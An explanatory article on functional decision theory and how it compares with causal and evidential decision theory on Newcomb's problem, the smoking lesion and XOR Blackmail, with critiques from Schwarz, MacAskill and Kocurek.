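# Functional decision theory and its answers to Newcomb's problem

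## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, and the two older theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in a 2017 paper. They proposed it as a rival to the two theories that have divided philosophers since the 1970s, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under all three, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. They recommend the same act in most everyday decisions, but different acts when somebody has predicted the agent's choice, or when her choice is a symptom of something she cares about and can't change.

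A student's bad excuse for not studying shows why the probabilities matter. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, puts numbers on the case. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has had fun instead of studying and 1 if she has studied; failing is worth -2 and -8 respectively. Not studying therefore dominates studying, because it is better whether she passes or fails. But studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Given those probabilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has -0.6, so she should study.

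Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only when the states that settle the outcome are independent of the act. Evidential theorists take this to mean that the act is no evidence about the state, while causal theorists take it to mean that the act has no influence on the state. The student's act is evidence about the state and also influences it, so theorists of both kinds agree that she can't rely on dominance reasoning.

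### Newcomb's problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb formulated the case on which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The figures here are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares use.

An agent faces two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor forecast which she would do. If he expected her to take only box B, he put the million in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The agent knows all of this, and she wants as much money as she can get.

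| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000, and nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million.

### The two calculations

EDT is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the rule as a formula to maximize:

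U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world such as "box B is full", and u(a, s) is how good the outcome of doing a in that state would be. P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is how confident the agent would be of s if she learned that she had done a. The sum runs over all the states.

For an agent in front of the boxes, learning that she had one-boxed would make her 99% confident of a full box B. Learning that she had two-boxed would make her 99% confident of an empty one. So:

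- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 in one passage, but correctly give $990,000 elsewhere in the same paper.) With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

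CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its formula differs from the evidential one in a single place:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The do(...) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention. The agent sets her act in her model of the world and recomputes only what the act causes. Everything else stays the same, including anything merely correlated with the act. Other causal theorists reach the same result without Pearl's formalism. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to his colleague David Lewis that the agent should use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to take one box, box B would be full", instead of a conditional probability. Since her act has no effect on a forecast already made, that conditional is exactly as probable as box B being full.

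Write p for the agent's probability that box B is full. Setting her act by hand leaves p alone.

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p. An agent who knows that she follows CDT can infer that the predictor has probably predicted that she would two-box, so her p should be about 0.01. She then expects only $11,000 from taking both boxes, but that is still $1,000 more than the $10,000 she expects from taking one.

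Both sides find their own answer obvious. One-boxers argue that the agent's only goal is money and that people who one-box end up with more of it. Schwarz supports two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into box B and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice in advance and can follow it even without such a friend. Two-boxers compare the one-boxers' millions to the wealth of people who fly business class, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't get rich from their tickets. On this view, the one-boxers did well because the predictor offered them a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, even though they took the smaller sum.

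The friend's advice is hard to fault if the contents of the box should be held fixed when comparing the acts. A one-boxer can reject that assumption and add that nearly everyone who follows such advice leaves with $1,000. But he must then say what should be held fixed instead. EDT's answer is to hold fixed nothing that the act is evidence about, which has an embarrassing consequence in another problem.

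### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, when it had become widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people, tobacco companies promoted the idea that an inherited condition might cause both a taste for smoking and a tendency to cancer, and that smoking itself was therefore harmless. This explanation was false, but philosophers have borrowed it for a thought experiment that assumes it is true.

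In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking has no effect on cancer. The agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

Most people who accept the stipulations think she should. She either has the lesion or she doesn't, and abstaining won't remove it. But consider the evidential sum. Suppose, as Yudkowsky and Soares do to keep the model simple, that smokers have the lesion and abstainers lack it. Then learning that she had refrained would make her 99% confident of escaping cancer, and learning that she had smoked would make her 99% confident of getting it:

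- Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Smoking: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, even though smoking is harmless here, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. A CDT agent calls her probability of avoiding cancer p, sees that smoking doesn't change p, and smokes for the extra $1,000.

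The figures match because the two problems, as far as EDT and CDT can represent them, are one problem under two sets of names. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the observation to a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and carry out the renaming term by term. In outline:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposition to one-box, or to two-box | No lesion, or lesion |
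| Taking one box, or both | Refraining, or smoking |
| Forecast of one-boxing, or of two-boxing | No cancer, or cancer |
| Box B full, or empty | Survival, or death |
| The $1,000 in box A | The $1,000 pleasure of smoking |

The evidential formula uses only probabilities and payoffs, which are identical in the two columns. The causal formula also uses the direction of causes, which is the same in both columns. In each, an earlier condition causes both the act and the thing the agent cares about, and the act does not cause that thing. So neither formula can represent what makes a predictor different from a lesion.

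Smoking does cause cancer in real life, and knowing this can distort one's judgment of the case, so Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses chewing gum instead. In this version, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers as a group die far more often because most of them carry the gene, yet chewing lowers everyone's risk. Following the evidential advice to abstain would therefore lead to more deaths.

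### Two pairs of answers, and a third

Gibbard and Harper distinguished two quantities that had both been called "expected utility". Value measures how good the news of an act would be, and utility measures how well the act brings about what the agent wants. EDT maximizes value and CDT maximizes utility. Gibbard and Harper argued that the second is the genuine expected utility, and they accepted two-boxing as a consequence.

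In their own example, King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Kings without charisma tend to do such things and also tend to be overthrown in revolts, though the deed doesn't cause the revolt. Newcomb's problem, they wrote, "has the same structure as the case of Solomon." If that is right, a rational agent must either one-box and refrain from smoking, as EDT recommends, or two-box and smoke, as CDT recommends. One-boxing and smoking may each seem attractive, but choosing both would mean treating the same problem in two different ways.

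Some evidential theorists deny that EDT forbids smoking. Their argument, called the tickle defense, is that the lesion causes smoking by making people want to smoke. Once an agent has noticed her craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. This may allow EDT to permit smoking, but Yudkowsky notes that the argument's proponents believe it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An agent who adopts it therefore smokes and two-boxes, which moves her from one of Gibbard and Harper's pairs to the other.

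FDT's defenders say that it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. They say both answers follow from one rule, that an agent should choose whichever output of her decision function (the mathematical function that her reasoning computes) would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 already aimed at the same pair of answers, and in 2009 Wei Dai had proposed an "updateless" theory on the blog *Less Wrong*. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein describe FDT as a successor to the timeless theory and a generalization of the updateless one, and they credit related ideas to the philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of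 March 2017, the timeless theory had "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", which FDT corrects. Soares and Levinstein took their paper to a workshop that May. MIRI announced Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper in October, in another *New paper* post, and the two revised it in May 2018. The longer paper didn't get into a philosophy journal. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post, reported that he had refereed it and recommended major revisions, but that the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. The *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version of the shorter paper, Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

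Nozick saw the difficulty for the third pair from the start. A two-boxer himself, he asked one-boxers to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the lesion that would justify ignoring dominance in the first but not in the others. He thought that even if nobody could name one, two-boxers would still have to explain why cases like the lesion seem so clear and Newcomb's problem doesn't.

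Yudkowsky's first candidate for a difference between the two problems is whether the agent would gain by committing herself in advance. A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing if she could do so before the predictor examined her, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill box B. On the figures above, it would raise her expected takings from $11,000 to $990,000. But she would pay nothing to commit herself to not chewing gum, because no resolution of hers can change her genes. The two problems therefore differ by causal standards.

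That isn't yet an argument for one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes. By then, a commitment can no longer affect what is in the boxes. To justify the third pair of answers, FDT's defenders need a difference between the two problems that still matters at that moment, and a rule that identifies it without having the answers built in.

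## How FDT chooses, and why it takes one box

According to FDT's defenders, a predictor differs from a lesion because it works out what the agent's reasoning will conclude. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduce the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even though the machines may differ in design and neither affects the other. A cosmic ray might have struck one machine's circuitry, but if neither makes an error, they must agree.

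This relation is called subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of each subjunctively depends on that function, meaning that if the function had a different output, both systems would behave differently. Their agreement doesn't require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a lot of history, but if humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on different sides of the universe, those calculators would agree just as well.

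Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her note depends on its output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidental match involves no subjunctive dependence. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

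In this view, a predictor has something like the second calculator. He builds a model of the agent, in his head, on paper or in a computer, and predicts that she will do whatever the model does. As long as he makes no errors, his prediction must match her act, because both depend on the function that her reasoning computes.

### The rule

FDT is CDT with subjunctive dependence in the place of causal dependence. The agent chooses the act a that maximizes

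E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome to her, and E is its expected value, the weighted average written out as a sum in the earlier formulas. P stands for her probabilities and x for what she has observed. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, whether causally, logically or mathematically. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her model of the world that represents the output of her decision function when the inputs are P, G and x. As in CDT, do(...) is an intervention, but on this variable.

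Her model therefore contains a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing. The model can include this variable without being circular because she can name the result before she knows its value. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

The three theories now differ only in what comes after the bar:

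- EDT: E(V | ACT = a). The agent keeps every correlation between her act and the rest of the world.
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a)). She keeps only the correlations that her act causes.
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)). She sets the output of her decision function and keeps whatever depends on that output.

The three quantities are equal when everything correlated with an act is also caused by it, which is why the theories agree about most everyday decisions.

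### The calculation in Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In her causal graph, the node for her decision function has arrows to her act and to the prediction. The prediction also depends on a separate node for whether the predictor is right this time. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. A CDT agent's graph has almost the same shape, with "predisposition" in place of the decision function. But the CDT agent intervenes on the act, which has no effect on the prediction.

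Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function, which affects both her act and the prediction. If she sets the output to one-boxing, she takes one box and the probability that it is full is 0.99, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to two-boxing, she takes both boxes and that probability is 0.01, so her expected payoff is $11,000. She therefore takes one box.

EDT gives the same figures, but an EDT agent gets her 0.99 from the correlation between acts and boxes, whatever produces that correlation. Fiona gets hers from the arrow between her decision function and the prediction, and without that arrow she would reason as a CDT agent does.

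Fiona can follow this reasoning in advance, so before she chooses she is about 99% sure that the million is in the box. She still takes only one box, because her confidence depends on her function outputting one-boxing. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that the same function outputs two-boxing. Under that supposition the 99% no longer applies, and the box is probably empty.

The FDT agent accepts that her choice doesn't cause the earlier forecast. Both depend on the same mathematical function, which doesn't exist at any particular time. Similarly, if two calculators do the same calculation a day apart, both may show 7336, but today's result doesn't cause yesterday's.

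Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if FDT were about what would happen if the agent took one box. Suppose that box B is an ordinary box, that it is in fact empty, and that the predictor has been wrong before. In normal English, if the agent took only that box, she would get nothing. Schwarz grants that with a very reliable predictor, the question of what she would get can be understood differently, so that the answer is a million. He advises FDT's defenders to drop such claims and say directly that an act should be evaluated by supposing that FDT outputs it. Stated this way, the theory no longer looks like a more careful version of the ordinary "what if" question, so its defenders need to argue that a different question should guide choice.

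### The dominance argument

Two-boxers can still appeal to dominance, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever box B holds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes CDT's view of what to hold fixed. In their view, a causal theorist who changes the act but not the prediction is changing what the agent's body does while her decision function still gives its old output. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. An FDT agent holds fixed the near-perfect match between prediction and act, so switching from one box to two makes her worse off. If dominance is defined by conditional probabilities, refusing to smoke even "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. Each theory has its own dominance principle, so dominance can't be a neutral test between them.

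A two-boxer who cites dominance is restating CDT, so he needs some other support for it. This neutralizes the dominance argument but doesn't refute it. He may still think that CDT holds the right things fixed, since the money is already in the box or it isn't. FDT's version of dominance begs the question against him just as badly.

The calculator comparison would be a stronger objection if it worked, because it would show that causal theorists imagine something incoherent. Schwarz denies that they do. When a causal theorist considers what would happen if the agent took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing too, but he doesn't change the prediction to match. The predictor may therefore be wrong in the case he imagines, which is possible because it is only 99% accurate. Fiona herself allows a 1% chance of finding the million if she takes both boxes. The remaining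 complaint is that a CDT agent ignores the predictor's accuracy when he compares his options, but the two sides already disagreed about whether he should.

### Does the prediction depend on the decision function?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post from August 2025, argues that one-boxing must be the answer once we assume subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. That is correct under FDT's rule. But the usual statement of Newcomb's problem specifies only that the predictor is reliable, and leaves open how he makes his predictions.

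In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. He might instead know how she has chosen before, or he might have painted box A in her favorite color, knowing that she would struggle to leave it behind.

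In the Scottish case, Fiona's graph has an arrow to the prediction from her nationality but not from her decision function. The box is equally likely to be full in both of her hypotheticals, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for wanting FDT, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

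Several commenters on his post replied that two-boxing is right here. An English agent can't become Scottish by turning down $1,000. One commenter, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, said that the right choice depends on whether the predictor uses features that the agent controls by deciding.

Abram Demski, who had also commented on a draft of the post, was more sympathetic to MacAskill. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, though he wasn't sure that one-boxing is right against predictors this crude. He added that dependence can be partial. Suppose the agent is one of the 10% of Scots who grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale is part of why she two-boxes. Supposing that she one-boxes might then mean supposing that the others who grew up with it do too, which would shift the national tendency a little, though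 perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

The replies seem right about nationality, but they also mean that FDT recommends one-boxing only in versions of Newcomb's problem where the forecast comes from something like the agent's own reasoning. Someone who favors one-boxing just because one-boxers end up rich will therefore sometimes disagree with FDT.

The predictor who relies on past choices is harder to classify. If the agent has faced this very problem before, her earlier choice arguably came from the same function, so supposing a different output now means supposing a different output then. If he has only watched her make other kinds of decisions, it isn't clear what she should suppose about those. Schwarz asks more generally whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem may hold fixed its outputs for all the others. If she may not, FDT will sometimes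 recommend an act because of the advantages of acting differently in another situation. The formula doesn't settle this, because it takes the graph as given.

MacAskill has a deeper worry, which applies even to a predictor who simulates the agent. He doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. Perhaps it computes the sum and then reverses the sign. Or perhaps people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, and both calculators compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. If so, whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm is also arbitrary, and FDT recommends one box under one description and two under another.

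One commenter answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their outputs correspond one to one, and that FDT requires nothing more. If the agent's simulation outputs "une boîte" when she outputs "one box", she can still see which pair of outputs is better. The answer works for this example because, even if the foreign calculator reverses the sign, its output still depends on the sum of 6288 and 1048, so there is subjunctive dependence under either description.

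FDT still needs a general account of which algorithms a physical process runs. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs very many algorithms at once, because its states can be mapped onto computational states in many ways. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm under one such mapping. An agent who supposed that the algorithm had a different output would then have to suppose a different economy too. Demski accepts that a good account must rule this out, and calls this problem one of the main obstacles to finding one. He thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems are conscious or suffering, but that doesn't help an FDT agent who has to choose before anyone finds it. Levinstein and Soares admit that a full statement of FDT also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and leave that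 to future work.

### Supposing the impossible

Even if the predictor plainly computes Fiona's function, she has to reason about something impossible. The function is a fixed mathematical object, so if it outputs one-boxing on certain inputs, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. Yet she must work out what would be true if it output two-boxing on those inputs. A statement about what would be true if something impossible were the case is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning with counterpossibles and that this is the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT.

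Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They didn't know how to define one, so they required the agent to start with a graph that already contains the answers. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but they had no such method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

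MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" for this reason, and a blog post of June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, complains that it is too underspecified to give any real recommendations. That complaint is too strong for Newcomb's problem, where anybody who accepts Fiona's two arrows can do the arithmetic. But the theorist draws those arrows using his own judgment of what depends on what. Demski replied to MacAskill that CDT also takes its graph as given, a point he credits to Yudkowsky, but conceded that people might reasonably have more faith in a method for finding the causal graph.

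Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weak support, because a mathematician with an open conjecture doesn't know which side is impossible, while Fiona can work out what her function outputs.

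Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona reasoned this way, she would conclude both that two-boxing would leave box B empty and that it would leave it full.

He also doubts that her probabilities would stay coherent. While she supposes that her function outputs two-boxing, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function doesn't. She would then be certain of arithmetic and also certain that one of its consequences is false, which the laws of probability forbid.

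The coherence problem casts doubt on whether FDT can rely on a representation theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999. The theorem derives the maximizing of expected utility from more basic constraints on an agent's preferences and judgments of likelihood. It leaves open which kind of supposition she uses to evaluate her acts, and Yudkowsky and Soares take it to cover FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz answers that it applies only if supposing something keeps the agent's probabilities coherent. He also sees a mismatch in cases of blackmail, because if FDT recommended refusing to pay, the blackmailer would probably foresee it and make no threat, so the agent would have nothing to refuse. Supposing that FDT recommends an act can thus make the act itself unlikely, and Joyce's theorem doesn't allow for that. FDT's defenders therefore can't simply rely on his theorem, but FDT could still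 be right without a representation theorem, and Schwarz himself calls one optional.

Demski answers the charge of incoherence with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities that doesn't require certainty about everything one's knowledge entails. He admitted that it had so far produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the suppositions FDT needs. He wrote that this difficulty would seem damning to him if any other approach could avoid it. He argued that none can, because physics is mathematics and causal theorists must therefore suppose mathematical falsehoods too, but he withdrew that argument when another commenter objected.

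Schwarz asks why Fiona can't avoid supposing something impossible by supposing instead that she is the kind of agent who two-boxes, since such agents clearly could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar version of FDT, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor forecasts the function she actually has. For the forecast to change, they argued, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like another one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

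Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks this problem depends on one reading of the phrase "my decision algorithm". "If the mayor were a woman" could be about the man who is now mayor, or about somebody else holding the office. In the same way, "if my decision algorithm output two-boxing" could be about the particular function the agent now computes, which makes the supposition impossible, or about whichever function she might have had, which makes it an ordinary possibility. On the second reading, a predictor who examined her would have found a different algorithm and made a different forecast. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, argues that this reading still yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. It also suits humans better, because hardly anyone knows which function describes their decision-making.

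The second reading avoids impossible suppositions, but it does not cover cases in which two systems agree without any common history. Suppose that the predictor never examined the agent and relied on a program that happens to compute the same function as she does, written by somebody who did not know of her. On the second reading, she should take both boxes, because the program would presumably have been the same if she had had a different algorithm. On the first reading, she should take one, because a different output of the function means a different output of the program. The example of the human and alien calculators has the same structure, and it was supposed to show how subjunctive dependence goes beyond causation.

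It also doesn't help an agent who is certain that she would have the same algorithm whatever its output was. Kocurek allows that a few people might become this certain, perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, but artificial agents with access to their own source code are likelier examples. FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start. For such agents the two readings are equivalent, so FDT must again evaluate counterpossibles.

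Kocurek thinks that Schwarz's worry about coherence has a solution even then. When we say that an agent's probabilities must be coherent, we use "not" in our own sense, but an agent who is supposing something impossible may be using it in a different one. She can then be certain of a sentence that she would write as "A and not A", and her probabilities can still obey the usual laws as we state them. On this view, supposing an impossibility means reinterpreting the words that express it and then asking what else would be true under the new interpretation. Only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek holds that context determines which. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which graphs serve them best in typical situations, though he would prefer an account of how an agent ought to assign these probabilities.

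## Why FDT smokes: where it parts from evidential decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona takes one box because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction. In her graph for the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from her decision function to her act, but none runs from it to the cancer, so she has no reason to give up smoking. FDT's defenders therefore have to justify drawing the two graphs differently.

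The forum post *Counterfactuals* shows why FDT's choice to smoke needs some justification. When we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, we imagine a different brain and so a different prediction. Why, then, don't we imagine a nonsmoker with the lesion when we imagine her smoking?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor models the agent's reasoning, whereas nothing on the causal path from the lesion to cancer does. The lesion affects what she wants before she starts to think, and whether she has the lesion does not depend on what she concludes.

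Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, locate the disagreement with EDT more exactly. Let K be everything the agent's choice doesn't influence. EDT weighs the possibilities for K by P(K | a), their probability given the act, so an act can look good just because it is a sign of a good K. CDT and FDT both use the unconditional probability P(K), and they differ only over what belongs in K. CDT includes a forecast made yesterday, while FDT excludes it because it depends on the agent's decision function. Both theories put the lesion in K. On this analysis, David Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" doesn't apply to FDT, even though FDT also one-boxes. A causal theorist can still object that FDT leaves the wrong things out of K.

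Yudkowsky and Soares also repeat the test of advance commitment with smoking in place of chewing gum. A CDT agent would commit in advance to taking one box, but not to refraining from smoking. Gibbard and Harper's renaming therefore leaves out a difference that matters even to CDT. But FDT uses a different criterion. If the predictor relied on a stranger's program that happened to compute the agent's decision function, committing in advance wouldn't change the program's output. A CDT agent would then refuse to commit to one box too, but Fiona would still take one box.

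### The smoking calculation

To work out what Fiona does, Yudkowsky and Soares must explain how a lesion could influence somebody who follows FDT. The lesion can't change the output of a fixed mathematical function, so they suppose that it changes her preferences, and therefore which function she runs. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at -$1 if she doesn't. She can't tell which of the two decision functions she is running.

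Suppose that Fiona does have the lesion, and that she gives this a probability of p. She considers each possible output of the function she is running. If she has the lesion, that output settles whether she smokes. If she doesn't, the other function controls her and she refrains. In neither case does the output change p. Someone with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, which is worth $10,000, and someone without it has a 99% chance, which is worth $990,000. So:

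- Smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 - p) × $990,000
- Refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 - p) × $990,000

Smoking is better than refraining by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that this function is in control. If p is 0.5, the expected total is $500,500 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining. In the evidential calculation, refraining was better by $979,000.

FDT's defenders get the answer they wanted, but from a very odd model in which Fiona has to compare her options using her own preferences without noticing what those preferences are. If she could see that smoking ranked higher, she could infer that she had the lesion, since only people with the lesion get that ranking. The philosopher Ellery Eells had already objected that agents who don't know their own desires are unrealistic.

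Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him, and add that the problem is unfair to EDT. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The correlation can hold only if the people around the EDT agent decide in some other way and she doesn't know it. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

Eells's tickle defense uses the same weakness to support EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, an agent who notices that she would enjoy a cigarette knows that she has the lesion, so even by the evidential formula smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, and EDT recommends smoking. The defense works whenever the lesion influences her choice only through something she can observe in herself. Schwarz adds that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued convincingly that medical cases of this type would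 have to be highly unusual. The smoking lesion is therefore weak evidence against EDT.

### XOR Blackmail

Levinstein and Soares use a different case, XOR Blackmail, in which the agent can know her own mind perfectly. Soares and a co-author, Fallenstein, had published it in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who is known to be honest and is never wrong, finds out whether the rumor is true. He also works out what she would do if he wrote to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

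- She has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she won't pay.

He explains all this in the letter. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both". Yudkowsky, who describes the case in *termite dilemma*, objects that it isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.)

Suppose the letter has arrived. If she pays, her house must be free of termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have them, so she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. The tickle defense doesn't help, because even if she knows all her desires and that she is about to pay, recipients who pay still have sound houses and those who refuse still have termites.

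A CDT agent refuses to pay, since paying won't remove any termites. Fiona refuses too, but she imagines the alternative differently. A CDT agent with the letter and the termites thinks that if he paid, he would still have both and be $1,000 poorer, which would mean that the infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona thinks that if her function had told her to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, and she would have had termites anyway.

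She therefore compares paying and refusing across all the cases, including those in which no letter comes. With a 10% chance of termites, the results are:

| | No termites (90%) | Termites (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | Letter comes; lose $1,000 | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | -$100,900 |
| Refusers | No letter; lose nothing | Letter comes; lose $1,000,000 | -$100,000 |

Payers and refusers have termites equally often. Being willing to pay affects only the circumstances in which the letter arrives, and it costs $900 on average. In a 2019 manuscript of their paper, Levinstein and Soares use a formula that charges payers the $1,000 even when no letter arrives. This changes the payers' average result to -$101,000, but refusing is better under either calculation.

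An EDT defender can answer that the agent has to decide after receiving the letter. Among people who receive it, those who pay always lose $1,000 and those who refuse always lose $1,000,000. One-boxers also argue against two-boxers by pointing out who ends up better off. FDT's defenders need to explain why this argument works in Newcomb's problem but not here.

Defenders of FDT can say that in the XOR blackmail problem, the predictor sends the letter only to people who will pay and have no termites, or who will refuse and have termites. Comparing the recipients therefore means comparing lucky people with unlucky ones. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, whether the million is in the box depends on the output of the agent's decision function.

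This answer is good if one accepts FDT's view of dependence, but EDT also has a difficulty of its own. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would pay up to $900 to bind herself to refuse, since her own formula gives refusers an expected loss $900 smaller. Once the letter arrives, she wants to pay what it demands. EDT's defender can reply that it is sometimes rational to bind oneself against an act that will later be rational. But causal theorists say the same about committing to one-box, so the defender can't then hold that reply against them.

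Isaacs and Levinstein accept that XOR Blackmail counts against EDT, but prefer a case without an exotic predictor. In their case, John's captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. The light is normally red with 90% probability if torture awaits him and 10% if it doesn't, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any later round. He is certain that he will decide the same way each time, and he now sees red.

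If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he might be in the second round, having seen green in the first, and in that case the probability is only 50%, so his overall confidence falls between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided he cares enough more about torture than about the dollar, even though paying only makes the light less informative. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar. The argument depends on a disputed question about how to treat evidence when one doesn't know which round it is, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that one of the competing answers would invalidate it.

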